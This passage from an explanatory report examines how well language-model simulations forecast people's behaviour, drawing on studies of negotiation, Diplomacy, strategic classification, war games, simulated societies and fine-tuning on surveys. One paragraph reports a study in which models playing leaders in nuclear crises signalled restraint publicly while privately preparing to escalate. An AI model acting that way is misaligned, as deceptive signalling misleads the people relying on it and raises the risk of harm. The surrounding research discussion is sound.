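A simulated tenant can hardly ignore the notice, because the agent has put the whole text in her prompt. It's more reliable to decide outside the model how much of the notice each persona sees. For example, if the association estimates from past surveys that 50% of tenants read its letters to the end, 20% read only the first two sentences and 30% read nothing, the agent can show personas the full notice, the first two sentences or nothing in the same proportions.

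This can change which notice looks better. If every tenant reads the whole notice, all 160 tenants without internet access learn from either Notice A or Notice C that they can still phone. With the estimates above, and assuming that these tenants read letters like everyone else, only 80 learn this from Notice A, because it mentions the phone line in its last sentence. Notice C opens with the phone number, so 112 learn it.

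The agent can handle misreadings in a similar way. It can give a persona a specific false belief, such as that the phone line closes on 1 March, instead of asking her to be confused. It can then ask what she does when her boiler breaks, so the model only has to work out what follows from the mistake. The association can ask a few tenants to explain the notice in their own words to find out which mistakes people make.

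Complaints to a newspaper are rare enough that even a realistic simulation could easily miss them. If each tenant independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contacting a reporter, the chance that at least one does is 86% among all 2,000 tenants but only 18% in a sample of 200 personas. The agent should therefore ask separately what story a local reporter could write about the change. If the story is about a pensioner with a leaking ceiling who thought she could no longer phone, the association can move the phone number to the top of the notice without knowing how likely the story is.

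## Can models anticipate counterparties who adapt?

A tenant who gets Notice A reacts to the notice, but the repair contractor reacts both to the association's offer and to what he thinks the association will do next. If he expects the association to improve a rejected offer, he may reject a first offer he'd be happy with. He won't reveal the lowest fee he would accept, and if holding out works this year, he'll probably hold out for longer next year.

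So far, language models seem much better at learning the rules of a contest than at predicting what the other players will do. But most of the evidence comes from games, and very little from real negotiations.

### How many steps ahead the other side thinks

A *best response is* the action that best serves someone's goals, given what they expect everyone else to do. Suppose the association can afford to pay the contractor up to 8% more per job, and its agent is considering an opening offer of 5%. A contractor who believes 5% is the limit accepts it. One who thinks a step further guesses that the association can pay more, so his best response is to refuse and wait for 8%. An agent that predicts this refusal opens with 2% instead, and a contractor who expects a low opening offer refuses that too.

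Real people stop reasoning after a few steps, which economists call *level-k reasoning*, where k is the number of steps. In the shekel game, the typical request of 17 is three steps down from 20. The agent can therefore err by assuming either too much reasoning or too little. If the contractor is busy and would have accepted 5% without thinking further, opening with 2% may only annoy him.

In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game that depends heavily on guessing what others will do. Two players secretly divide the same number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. With ten troops and three battlefields, a 5-4-1 split beats 4-3-3 but loses to 6-0-4, so no split is safe against every opponent. More than 200 people took part in the first tournament, and people outperformed language models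 overall. They seemed to base their splits on the rules of the game and pay little attention to whether their opponents were people or models. If contractors behave similarly, they may bargain with an AI agent much as they would with a human buyer.

### Knowing the rules without knowing the players

The most detailed evidence comes from Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They split a forecast into what the others will do and what will happen as a result:

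P(result | history, agent's action) = sum over the others' possible actions of P(others' actions | history, agent's action) × P(result | history, everyone's actions)

For the 5% offer, the calculation might look like this:

| Contractor's reply | Probability | Chance that repairs stay on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 50% | 90% |
| Asks for 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Gives notice | 10% | 20% |

The overall chance is 0.5 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 75%. But if the real probabilities of the three replies are 20%, 60% and 20%, the chance is 64%. The agent's estimate would be 11 percentage points too high, even though every figure in the last column is right.

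Ni and colleagues measured the two parts using records of people playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. Language models had to predict the next board position, either from everyone's orders or from one player's orders alone. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples from such games and prompted GPT-6-Sol without training it.

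| Boards predicted exactly | Given everyone's orders | Given only the agent's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Assuming every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |

Qwen3-8B did worst when armies and fleets were moving and could block one another. Given every player's orders, it predicted 30.8% of those boards exactly. Given only the agent's orders, it predicted 1.8% exactly, about the same as assuming the other six players did nothing.

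More training data taught the model the rules but did little to help it predict the other players. When Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 320,000 examples, its score rose to 93.8% when it was given everyone's orders, but to just 24.4% when it was given only the agent's. Using larger models or adding records of earlier moves also helped little.

Predicting the whole board exactly is hard because one misplaced fleet makes the prediction wrong. A model that predicted each of 20 orders with 90% accuracy would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time. The models' accuracy on individual orders was far below 90%. Qwen3-8B predicted 30.7% of the other players' orders correctly and GPT-6-Sol 20.7%, compared with 22.6% for a baseline that always predicted each unit's most common order in past games. Even DipNet, a specialised program trained on far more human games, predicted only 45.9% correctly.

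Models scored somewhat higher when asked to predict the other players' behaviour before predicting the result. GPT-6-Sol's score rose from 7.5% to 11.9%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 20.8% to 22.9% after training on that format. An agent can do the same with little extra effort by predicting what the contractor will do before predicting how the repairs will go.

### When other people's moves matter less

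Ni and colleagues ran the same comparison on Polymarket, where traders bet on future events. The models predicted whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Without the other traders' orders, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 60.2%, and GPT-6-Sol's from 54.6% to 48.5%. These drops aren't directly comparable with those in Diplomacy, because choosing among three outcomes is much easier than predicting a whole board.

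When the agent placed a large order, knowing the other traders' orders raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B by only about one point, since the agent's own order often drove the price. When the agent did nothing, the same knowledge raised accuracy by about 22 points. The association should trust a forecast more when its own action largely determines the result. It can predict fairly safely that paying an overdue invoice will end the contractor's reminders, but his response to a new fee depends much more on him.

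### Plans that work only in the simulation

An agent that misjudges the other players will also misjudge how well its own plans will work. To measure this, Ni and colleagues had DipNet choose one player's orders for ten phases of Diplomacy while a language model predicted the board after each phase. They then replayed those orders in the real game against six opponents that DipNet also controlled. A plan succeeded if the player finished with at least as many supply centres (the places that players compete for) as it had at the start.

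| What the language model knew | Success in the simulation | Success in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, agent's orders only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, agent's orders only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, everyone's orders | 55.6% | 50.6% |

DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time when it was given the real board before each move, so planning inside a language model was worse than not using one. The replay somewhat overstates the danger, because it carried out all ten phases without adjusting the orders to what had happened. An agent negotiating with the contractor can read his reply before making its next offer, and should discard the rest of its plan if the reply differs from its prediction.

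Comparing several options didn't solve the problem in another test, where the agent considered up to ten sets of orders before each round of movement and chose the one with the best predicted result. Having more options helped when the language model was given the opponents' orders, and a model trained on 320,000 examples then did nearly as well as the game's own rules engine. When the model was given only the agent's orders, the agent gained almost nothing. Adding more options kept raising the predicted gain but not the real gain, partly because the option with the highest score is often one whose result the model has overestimated.

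The models also had trouble telling when a change of plan would make no difference. Ni and colleagues held the other players' orders fixed and changed the agent's orders in ways that left the next board the same. Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board 59.6% of the time when it didn't know the other players' orders, and 29.4% of the time when it did. Without those orders, it may imagine different opponents for each version. An agent comparing offers of 4% and 5% could make the same mistake by imagining a reasonable contractor for one offer and an angry one for the other. It can reduce this risk by first writing down the contractor's aims and limit, then using the same description for both offers.

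DipNet's opponents always follow the same policy and never learn from earlier games, so the tests of plans leave out much of what makes the contractor difficult. Ni and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to people or to opponents who learn.

### Reading intentions from messages

People often reveal their plans when they negotiate, so their messages should make their actions easier to predict. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy at a human level while exchanging messages with the other players. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the conversation and the board, planned its own moves around those predictions, and wrote messages to suit the plan. However, it was built for one game and had far more specialised machinery than a language model with a prompt.

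Ni and colleagues tested the simpler approach on Diplomacy games in which players exchange messages. They gave the models the messages that the agent had sent or received in the current phase. A Qwen3-1.7B model trained on such games predicted 18.3% of boards exactly without the messages and 18.2% with them. GPT-6-Sol improved from 8.9% to 11.1% with the messages, but it reached 10.2% when the researchers blanked out the message text, so the words can account for only about one percentage point of the gain.

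This is only weak evidence that messages are useless, because 44% of the cases contained none and the models saw only the current phase. Players may also lie, and a promise is more informative if you know whether the sender kept the last one. To predict the contractor's reaction, the agent should probably give the model a record of what he said in earlier negotiations and what he then did.

### Adapting to an announced rule

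People can act strategically without negotiating. The association's new policy keeps the phone line open for emergencies, which gives a tenant with a dripping tap a reason to say her kitchen is flooding.

Researchers call this problem *strategic classification*. An organisation announces a rule for sorting people, and people change what the rule looks at to get a better result. The standard formula assumes that each person makes a best response:

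best response = the z that maximises f(z) − c(x, z)

Here x describes the person as they are now, z is a description they could change to, f(z) is the value of the decision they would then get, and c(x, z) is the cost of changing. Suppose a fast repair is worth £40 to the tenant, and exaggerating costs her the equivalent of £5 in embarrassment:

- Report a drip: £0 − £0 = £0
- Report a flood: £40 − £5 = £35

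The formula predicts that she will report a flood. If the association announces a £50 charge for every false emergency and she expects to be caught, exaggerating is worth £40 − £55 = −£15, so she reports the drip. A forecast based on last year's calls would miss both changes, because tenants had no such rule to respond to then.

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared formula-based responses with advice from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings. Each person had a fixed amount of effort to put into changing things such as their education, income or self-reported computer skills. The table shows how much each method raised the average score used to make the decision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

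| Setting | Formula | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 29.0 | 2.2 | 20.3 |
| Personal income | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Law school admission | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Loan approval | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Public assistance | 6.3 | −1.4 | 0.5 |

In the hiring setting, the formula allocated most of the effort to self-reported computer skills, which are easy to inflate, while GPT-4o split it mainly between those skills and education. The approaches differed most in public assistance, where people score higher if they appear worse off. Following the formula meant lowering one's apparent education, but both models advised people to raise it. Xie and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences favours advice that sounds positive. A model with that tendency could easily fail to predict that tenants will make their problems sound worse.

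The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the formula used numerical details of the rule while the models received only a general description. It also can't show which method predicts people better, because no real person responded to any of the rules. Xie and colleagues consider the models' more varied and balanced advice more humanlike. They may be right, because many people wouldn't lie about a flood even if they would gain from it. But the models were asked for advice, which people don't always follow.

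The association can use both the formula, to work out what a determined tenant could gain by exaggerating, and a few calls from past emergencies, to see how many tenants do exaggerate.

### War games against human choices

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with experienced people in a war game. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the US and China, and three GPT models simulated similar teams. In the first move, the teams recommended how American ships should respond to Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the second, they dealt with the aftermath of a weapon misfiring and causing Chinese casualties.

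GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts this closely on fewer actions, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 also had dangerous tendencies, such as firing on Chinese boats more often than the other two models did.

Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or, in other runs, as an aggressive sociopath. This made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated teammates rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss the decision. If a model plays a patient contractor and a desperate one in the same way, changing the contractor's description won't help the agent choose an offer. All three models are now old, so an agent's developer should repeat the test with a current one.

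A newer comparison suggests that models agree with people less as a situation develops. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and options as teams of American students. The four simulations covered crises such as a dispute over Greenland and a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. Three of the simulations had a second round, in which agreement was 16% to 33%.

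With three to six options per decision, random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round results may be no better than chance. But the students weren't experts, and a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first. Agreement was lowest in the Greenland simulation and highest in the wildfire one, which called for more cooperation. The models' stated reasons were mostly about stability and coordination, and rarely about how to beat a rival.

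Models can also escalate conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On every turn, each model predicted its rival's next action, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The models sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to escalate, and none gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75% of those with one, so a rival who had studied only the games without a deadline would have badly underestimated it. The contractor may likewise bargain very differently in the week before his contract ends.

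Only models played these games, so the results can't show whether models predict people. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues for this reason that the study offers little insight into nuclear conflicts that humans control. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), reports on a war game in which people from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. NSI found that the AI could sustain an effective opponent that put pressure on the human players. That makes it useful for practice, but doesn't show that it behaved as Russia would.

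A single run can also mislead an agent about what a model would do. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same questions five times each, with the answer options in random order. In scenarios about nuclear escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. An agent that asks once whether the contractor will refuse may therefore act on an answer that would change if it asked again. Repeating the question shows how much the model's answers vary, but the contractor may be more or less predictable than those answers.

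### A test with real counterparties

To settle this question, researchers would need to record forecasts of real people's moves over several rounds. They could recruit a few hundred contractors to negotiate for real money and have an agent choose at random between two or three reasonable offers. Before each offer, a language model would estimate the probabilities that the contractor accepts, asks for more or walks away. Experienced buyers would forecast the same replies, and so would a simple rule that predicts each contractor will repeat their last reply.

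The later rounds would matter most. If the model beat the simple rule in the first round but not in the third, it could predict how a stranger opens a negotiation but not how he adapts. The researchers should also score the predicted replies separately from the predicted results, which Ni and colleagues' split allows, because a good score for results could hide poor predictions of what the contractor will do.

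War games allow an easier version of the test. Researchers could show a model a team's first move and ask it to forecast the second, rather than having it play the game, using games whose results are unpublished. Other experts should make the same forecasts, because if they also get only 30% right, a model that gets 30% is doing as well as anyone can expect. To test forecasts of how people respond to announced rules, an organisation could give randomly chosen groups different rules for earning a small bonus, then check whether a model had predicted how each group would change its behaviour and how many people would cheat.

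## Can simulated societies forecast collective reactions?

To forecast a reaction that spreads through the residents' group chat, the agent has to let the simulated tenants react to one another. If each one reads the notice alone, none of them will see a neighbour's screenshot that could turn them against the website.

Some simulated societies reproduce familiar patterns of group behaviour, but there is little evidence that they can forecast how a particular group will react to something new. They have a better record of helping people find gaps in a plan.

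### The parts of a simulated society

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, describe a simulation of Twitter users during American protest movements. It has the five parts that most such simulations need:

- The population is 1,000 users modelled on people who really took part. A language model plays the 300 most active and influential, and simple formulas update the opinions of the other 700.
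- The network of followers determines whose posts each user sees.
- The users played by the language model have a memory, which includes their real past tweets.
- A turn rule divides a week into 14 turns of 12 hours. On each turn, these users can post, retweet, reply, like something or do nothing.
- Events enter as news. In the simulation about abortion rights, the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* appears on the first turn and a report of arrests at protests on the twelfth.

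For the housing association, the notice would be the news and the group chat would be part of the network. Researchers call group behaviour that arises from such interactions *emergent*. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) reserves the term for the most complex systems.

Tenants affect each other's reactions in several ways. Reposting changes who sees a message, so a tenant who never opened the letter may see a neighbour's angry photo of it. Tenants also copy what others do, even when their own opinion of the website stays the same. The effect of a boycott depends on how many people join, so refusing to book online achieves little if five tenants do it and a lot if 500 do.

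### How one person can change the forecast

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold models, in which simple individual rules lead to unpredictable collective results. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before she joins in.

Suppose 100 tenants are considering a boycott, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The tenant with a threshold of 0 starts. The tenant with a threshold of 1 now sees one person boycotting and joins, which makes two, enough for the next tenant. This continues until all 100 have joined.

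If the single threshold of 1 rises to 2, the first tenant still starts the boycott, but nobody is willing to join a boycott of one. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of people boycotting falls from 100 to 1.

Simulated answers usually vary less than real ones, which is a serious problem here. If a simulation gets the average threshold right but halves the spread, the thresholds run from about 25 to 74. Nobody is then willing to go first, so the simulation predicts no boycott.

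Chance matters too, even if the agent knows exactly how thresholds are distributed. If each of the 100 tenants gets a random threshold from 0 to 99, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that nobody has a threshold of 0, in which case nobody joins. All 100 join in about 3% of cases. Because the outcome varies this much, the agent would learn very little from a single run.

Some groups are less fragile. If 30 tenants will boycott whatever the others do and 70 never will, the boycott has 30 people, and small errors in the thresholds of the other 70 don't change that. The agent usually won't know which kind of group it faces, so it should vary the thresholds a little and check whether the forecast changes.

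### From a small town to a million users

Social Simulacra (2022) filled an imitation of Reddit with generated conversations. Its developers tested whether people could tell these conversations from real ones, according to *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). Generative Agents (2023) simulated a town of 25 inhabitants who passed on information, formed relationships and organised activities together. Crowdworkers rated how believable the inhabitants were. Neither test involved a forecast, and a believable character can still act differently from the person it represents.

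Later systems were much larger. AgentSociety put 10,000 simulated people in a city with realistic infrastructure, and OASIS simulated up to a million social media users. OASIS also tested the *herd effect*, in which an early like or dislike on a Reddit comment influences later votes. The simulated users showed the effect more strongly than people do. In the boycott example, this would be like giving every tenant too low a threshold and predicting boycotts that never happen. Too little variety among the simulated tenants can instead make the simulation miss boycotts that do happen, so the agent can't assume its forecasts are always wrong in the same direction.

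The simulation of protest movements came closer to a forecast, because researchers compared it with how opinion on Twitter changed during real events. The simulated trend correlated more strongly with the real one when a language model played the influential users than when formulas controlled all users.

| Movement | Best result with formulas only | Best result with a language model added |
|---|---|---|
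| MeToo | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Abortion rights | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.45 | 0.61 |

However, the simulation had information that no forecaster would have. The researchers chose the users from people who had taken part in each event and supplied later news at the right moments. The events were in the past, so the language model may have been trained on accounts of them. An agent about to send a notice doesn't know who will get involved or what will happen three days later. A simulation of the tenants' group chat, for example, could easily leave out a nephew who works for the local newspaper. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) points out that people join, leave and return during online events, so a forecast has to predict who will take part as well as what they will do.

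The results for individual users are also weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. The model predicted whether a user would support, oppose or stay neutral with 90% to 97% accuracy, but its F1 score, which can be low when a model misses rare answers, was only 0.34 to 0.37. If that score is an average over the three positions, a model that always guessed the most common one could get about 0.32. The simulation was probably poor at identifying the few people who disagreed with everyone else, and those people can start or stop a cascade.

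### Reproducing the past and forecasting the future

Zhang and colleagues also report a simulation of consumer confidence, a monthly measure of how households feel about the economy. A model answered survey questions as 5,000 American households, using information available before each month's survey. The results correlated at 0.96 with the official index from January 2020 to March 2026.

The simulation blended each month's figure with the official value for the month before, and removing this step in a separate test increased the average error from 1.36 to 2.53 points. All 75 months also came before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may include some of the official figures. The study also checks the three months after the cutoff, but three months are too few to show much. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the method can predict a boycott, because the simulated households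 react to news and not to one another.

*SocietyBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the development of real social events, which it distinguishes from generating a plausible society. It evaluates six leading language models and three agent systems at 125 points in events from five areas of life. The best language model scored 75.0 out of 100. Scores on a single measure differed by up to 21.4 points between events, so an agent that correctly forecasts one controversy may do much worse on the next. The benchmark doesn't show whether simulating the people involved produces better forecasts than asking a model what will happen.

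Some tests of simulated societies use only data from language models. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), for example, compares predictions with the models' recorded behaviour. This can show that a method reproduces a simulation's results with less computation, but not that either the method or the simulation matches how people behave.

*Preregistered* forecasts, which researchers put on record before the event, would be stronger evidence than the protest and consumer confidence results, because nearly all of those results are reconstructions of the past.

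### Trying out policies on simulated people

Forecasting public reaction is especially appealing when a policy would be expensive or risky to test. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) presents VacSim, in which 100 simulated people read news, talk within a network and change how willing they are to be vaccinated. Strong policies generally reduced their hesitancy. A health authority would still need to know whether a strong policy might harden opposition among people who distrust the authority, and a simulation whose people are too agreeable could easily miss that reaction.

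In *Multi-Generative Agent Collective Decision-Making in Urban Planning*, Gao, Xu and Dao (2024) had eight simulated stakeholders discuss a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and choose between low-income housing and a shopping mall. They based the stakeholders on interviews with local people, and compared versions of the simulation with and without discussion, demographic details and descriptions of daily life. But they had invented both proposals for the simulation, so there was no real public reaction to compare with the simulated one.

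Zhang and colleagues compared simulated households with real ones in Chicago. Their simulation starts with the city's 2010 population, moves 15% of households at random, and then lets a language model decide where households go next. They measured segregation between Black and white residents with an index that runs from 0 (evenly mixed) to 1 (completely separate). The random moves lowered the index from 0.835 to 0.716, and the moves chosen by the language model raised it to 0.782, reversing a little over half of the drop.

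This shows that the simulation can partly restore a known pattern, but the researchers had built much of that pattern into it. They started most households at their real locations and took the households' preferences about neighbours from published studies. In a test on part of the city, segregation fell when the prompt left out race. These results don't show how residents would react to a new housing policy.

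In China's national programme for buying medicines, companies bid to supply hospitals. Researchers simulated the bidding and compared the simulated winners with the real ones. Programs that learned to bid by trial and error were the most accurate, at 75%. Bidders controlled by language models reached 66%, compared with 64% for bidders following fixed rules, so the language models' ability to discuss a bid fluently seems to have added very little.

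### Believable is not the same as accurate

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on simulated societies found in a March 2025 search. In 15 of them, the only checks were subjective, such as asking people whether the simulation seemed believable. In another seven, subjective checks were the main evidence. Some researchers had a language model judge whether the simulated people were realistic. Most papers relied on a single run, and none did the tests needed to show how much the result depended on the settings.

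Even comparisons with real data can measure the wrong thing. Researchers often simulate social media to learn how a change to the platform would affect its users, but then check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. If the association wants to know how fast a complaint will spread, it should compare the timing and number of simulated reposts with those of past complaints.

Larooij and Törnberg don't think language models have solved the old problems of social simulation, and suspect the models have made some of those problems worse. But the field is young, and later work may be more careful. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared their results with real data. Fewer than half checked whether simulated behaviour varied enough, and most of those that did found less variation than among people.

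Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to claim only what a simulation can support. They distinguish realistic individuals from a realistic mix of individuals. Some patterns, such as segregation in a simple model of a city, can appear even when everyone follows the same rule. Others, such as the boycott, depend on differences between people. For those, they want researchers to report how much behaviour varies and to claim only broad patterns if it varies too little.

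Under this approach, the association could use a simulation to learn that complaints might spread from the group chat to people who have never used the website, but it shouldn't use the same simulation to announce that 340 tenants will join a boycott. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also calls for more checks.

### Simple models and talkative agents

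Before language models, many researchers preferred simulations that were obviously unrealistic. The Bass model, which dates from 1969, describes how a new product spreads using only two influences:

share of people who adopt now = (p + q × share who already have) × share who haven't yet

Here p is the effect of advertising and other outside influences, and q is the effect of other people. Suppose p is 10% and q is 30% per week for the repairs website. Of the 2,000 tenants, 200 register in the first week, 234 in the second and 259 in the third. If the website works badly and tenants stop recommending it, q might fall to 15%, and the weekly figures would be 200, 207 and 208. It is easy to see why the second forecast is lower, because only q has changed.

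In the 2026 article *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell imagine rebuilding this model with talking agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. This soon causes problems. If each step represents a year, one conversation has to stand for a year of changing opinions. If Novy and Stony chat naturally, most of what they say is irrelevant, but if the prompt keeps them on topic, the researchers are partly scripting the result. Stony also has to be cautious but still able to change his mind. The simulation produces thousands of conversations and has no q to adjust, so nobody can easily explain why adoption was fast or slow.

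This is a thought experiment, and it mainly concerns simulations meant for explanation. Zeng and colleagues rate language-model agents as weak for explanation and mixed for prediction. They think the agents are better suited to role-play, training and rehearsing negotiations, where the words themselves matter.

The Bass model doesn't account for what a notice says, though, and someone has to estimate its two numbers. The association could use simulated tenants to find out what people might misunderstand or complain about, and a simple model to explore how far a complaint could spread. The protest simulation combines approaches in a similar way, using formulas for most of its users.

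### Planning an evacuation with 13,000 agents

The best evidence that simulated societies can be useful comes from a project that didn't aim for exact forecasts. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with a university's emergency planning team for 16 months. Their first simulation had 100 students reacting to a lockdown announcement and spreading misinformation. The planners didn't trust it because much of the real conversation would happen in private channels, where nobody could check the results.

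The researchers switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which they could observe. They showed a version with 500 agents to the planners, who noticed that it left out narrow aisles, people with disabilities and the volunteers who direct the crowd. The next version had 3,000 agents and included all of these. The planners used recordings of it to train volunteers before the ceremony in May 2025.

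The simulation had included only students and volunteers, but more than half of the people at the actual ceremony were family and friends, and the worst congestion came when students went to find them. The researchers then added families and expanded the simulation to almost 13,000 agents. GPT-4.1 made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while a conventional program moved them around the stadium. Three members of the planning team agreed that the simulation now matched a normal ceremony.

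They then used it to compare evacuation plans. Moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an exit in the northwest corner cut by 23% the time it took for 80% of people to leave. A planner suggested another exit behind the stage, but it was less effective, so the team dropped the idea.

The team adopted guidance for volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and introduced different procedures for different types of emergency. The northwest exit went to a formal feasibility review.

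None of this proves that the simulation can predict an emergency. The researchers had rebuilt it after watching the ceremony, so matching that ceremony wasn't a forecast. The version they built beforehand had missed the cause of the worst congestion. Frightened people may also behave very differently from people leaving a graduation. The researchers didn't test whether the changes made anyone safer, or whether a conventional crowd simulation would have led to the same exit recommendation.

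The planners still learned from the mistakes. They hadn't mentioned disabled people or families when the project began, but noticed the omission when they saw a simulation without those groups. Li and colleagues think the approach works best when users can observe an ordinary version of the event and have the power to change the plan.

The housing association meets the second condition better than the first, since its staff may not be in the residents' group chat. It could start by simulating last year's change to rubbish collection and asking housing officers and a few tenants what the simulation missed. They might point out that half the estate goes to the caretaker for help, and that nobody has told him about the website. The association could then brief him and have a reply ready for when someone posts a screenshot of a failed booking, but it still wouldn't know how many tenants would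 join a boycott.

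## Does training on human responses make simulations more faithful?

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on records of what people said or did. This changes the model itself, whereas a prompt specifies whom the model should play and a statistical correction adjusts its answers afterwards. Fine-tuning usually brings simulated answers closer to human ones, even on questions and experiments that weren't in the training data. But some kinds of fine-tuning improve predictions about individuals while reducing variety across the simulated group.

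### What each kind of training rewards

Suppose 60% of the tenants who fit a certain persona register for online repairs and 40% don't.

Supervised training on individual answers shows the model one persona, one question and that person's answer at a time. The penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the real answer. If it gives registering a probability of p, the average penalty is:

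penalty = −(0.6 × ln p + 0.4 × ln(1 − p))

The penalty is 0.98 at p = 0.9 and 0.67, the lowest possible, at p = 0.6. The model therefore does best by learning the real split, even though each tenant gave only one answer.

Researchers can also train the model on the split itself, which they can often take from a published table. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the real one:

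penalty = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / p) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / (1 − p))

This is 0 at p = 0.6 and 0.31 at p = 0.9. The gap between the two forecasts is the same as before, so both methods favour the same forecast. They mainly differ in the data they need.

Rewarding a model for exact matches, or choosing a simulator by its accuracy, favours predicting the most common response for everyone. Always answering "registers" matches 60% of these tenants, while giving the two answers at random in the right proportions matches only 52%. The same problem arises after training if an agent always takes the model's most likely answer.

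For conversations, developers train the model to predict the human's next message instead of the assistant's. If people wrote only "wrong reservation", the model learns to write only that.

### Training on past experiments

SocSci210 is a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American social science experiments. Its developers trained open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, came 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than Qwen2.5-14B, the model they started from, and 13% closer than GPT-4o.

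The distance in the table measures how far simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones.

| Method, tested on unseen experiments | Distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every answer | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B as released | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 0.161 | 73.2% |
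| Qwen2.5-14B trained on individual answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on contrasting pairs | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Estimated best possible | 0.125 | – |

The 26% improvement is over a weak baseline, since the released model's distance was no better than giving every answer an equal chance. Telling the released model to reason first achieved most of the improvement without any training. The trained model's advantage over GPT-4o with five examples is smaller, at about 6%. Still, the trained model is probably much smaller than GPT-4o, and it got about two-thirds of the way from its starting point to the best possible distance.

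Training on individual answers made the overall distribution of simulated answers more accurate but made predictions for individuals less accurate, as in the example with 60% and 52%. Training on contrasting pairs teaches the model to rank a person's real answer above the answer of someone with different demographics, which rewards telling people apart. This improved both measures, but it improved the distribution less than half as much as training on individual answers did.

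The gains were much larger when the training data included part of the same experiment. The developers trained Llama 3 8B on 75% of the conditions (the different versions that participants saw) and tested it on the rest. Its distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. When they held out some of the questions instead, the distance fell by 49%.

Predicting an unseen condition is like forecasting how tenants will react to Notice C after showing Notices A and B to real tenants. If the wording made little difference, copying the answers from A and B would also do well, but the comparison leaves that method out and includes only untrained models, other kinds of training, and guessing that every answer is equally likely. An association that hasn't shown any notice to anyone should expect a result closer to the 26%.

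A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the treatment effect. Li and Ji found that realistic answers and accurate effects often don't go together, so the 40 experiments would be more informative if the developers also scored the predicted differences between conditions.

### Training on the opinions of groups

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on the answer distributions of 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Democrats and people earning less than $30,000. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys. They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

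Training reduced the distance from human answers by 32% to 42% compared with the best prompt for each of the four models. The paper's headline figure is 46%, but that doesn't match the distances it lists. On the General Social Survey, the largest model's distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. The distance between two samples of real people was 0.033, so training removed about half of the avoidable error.

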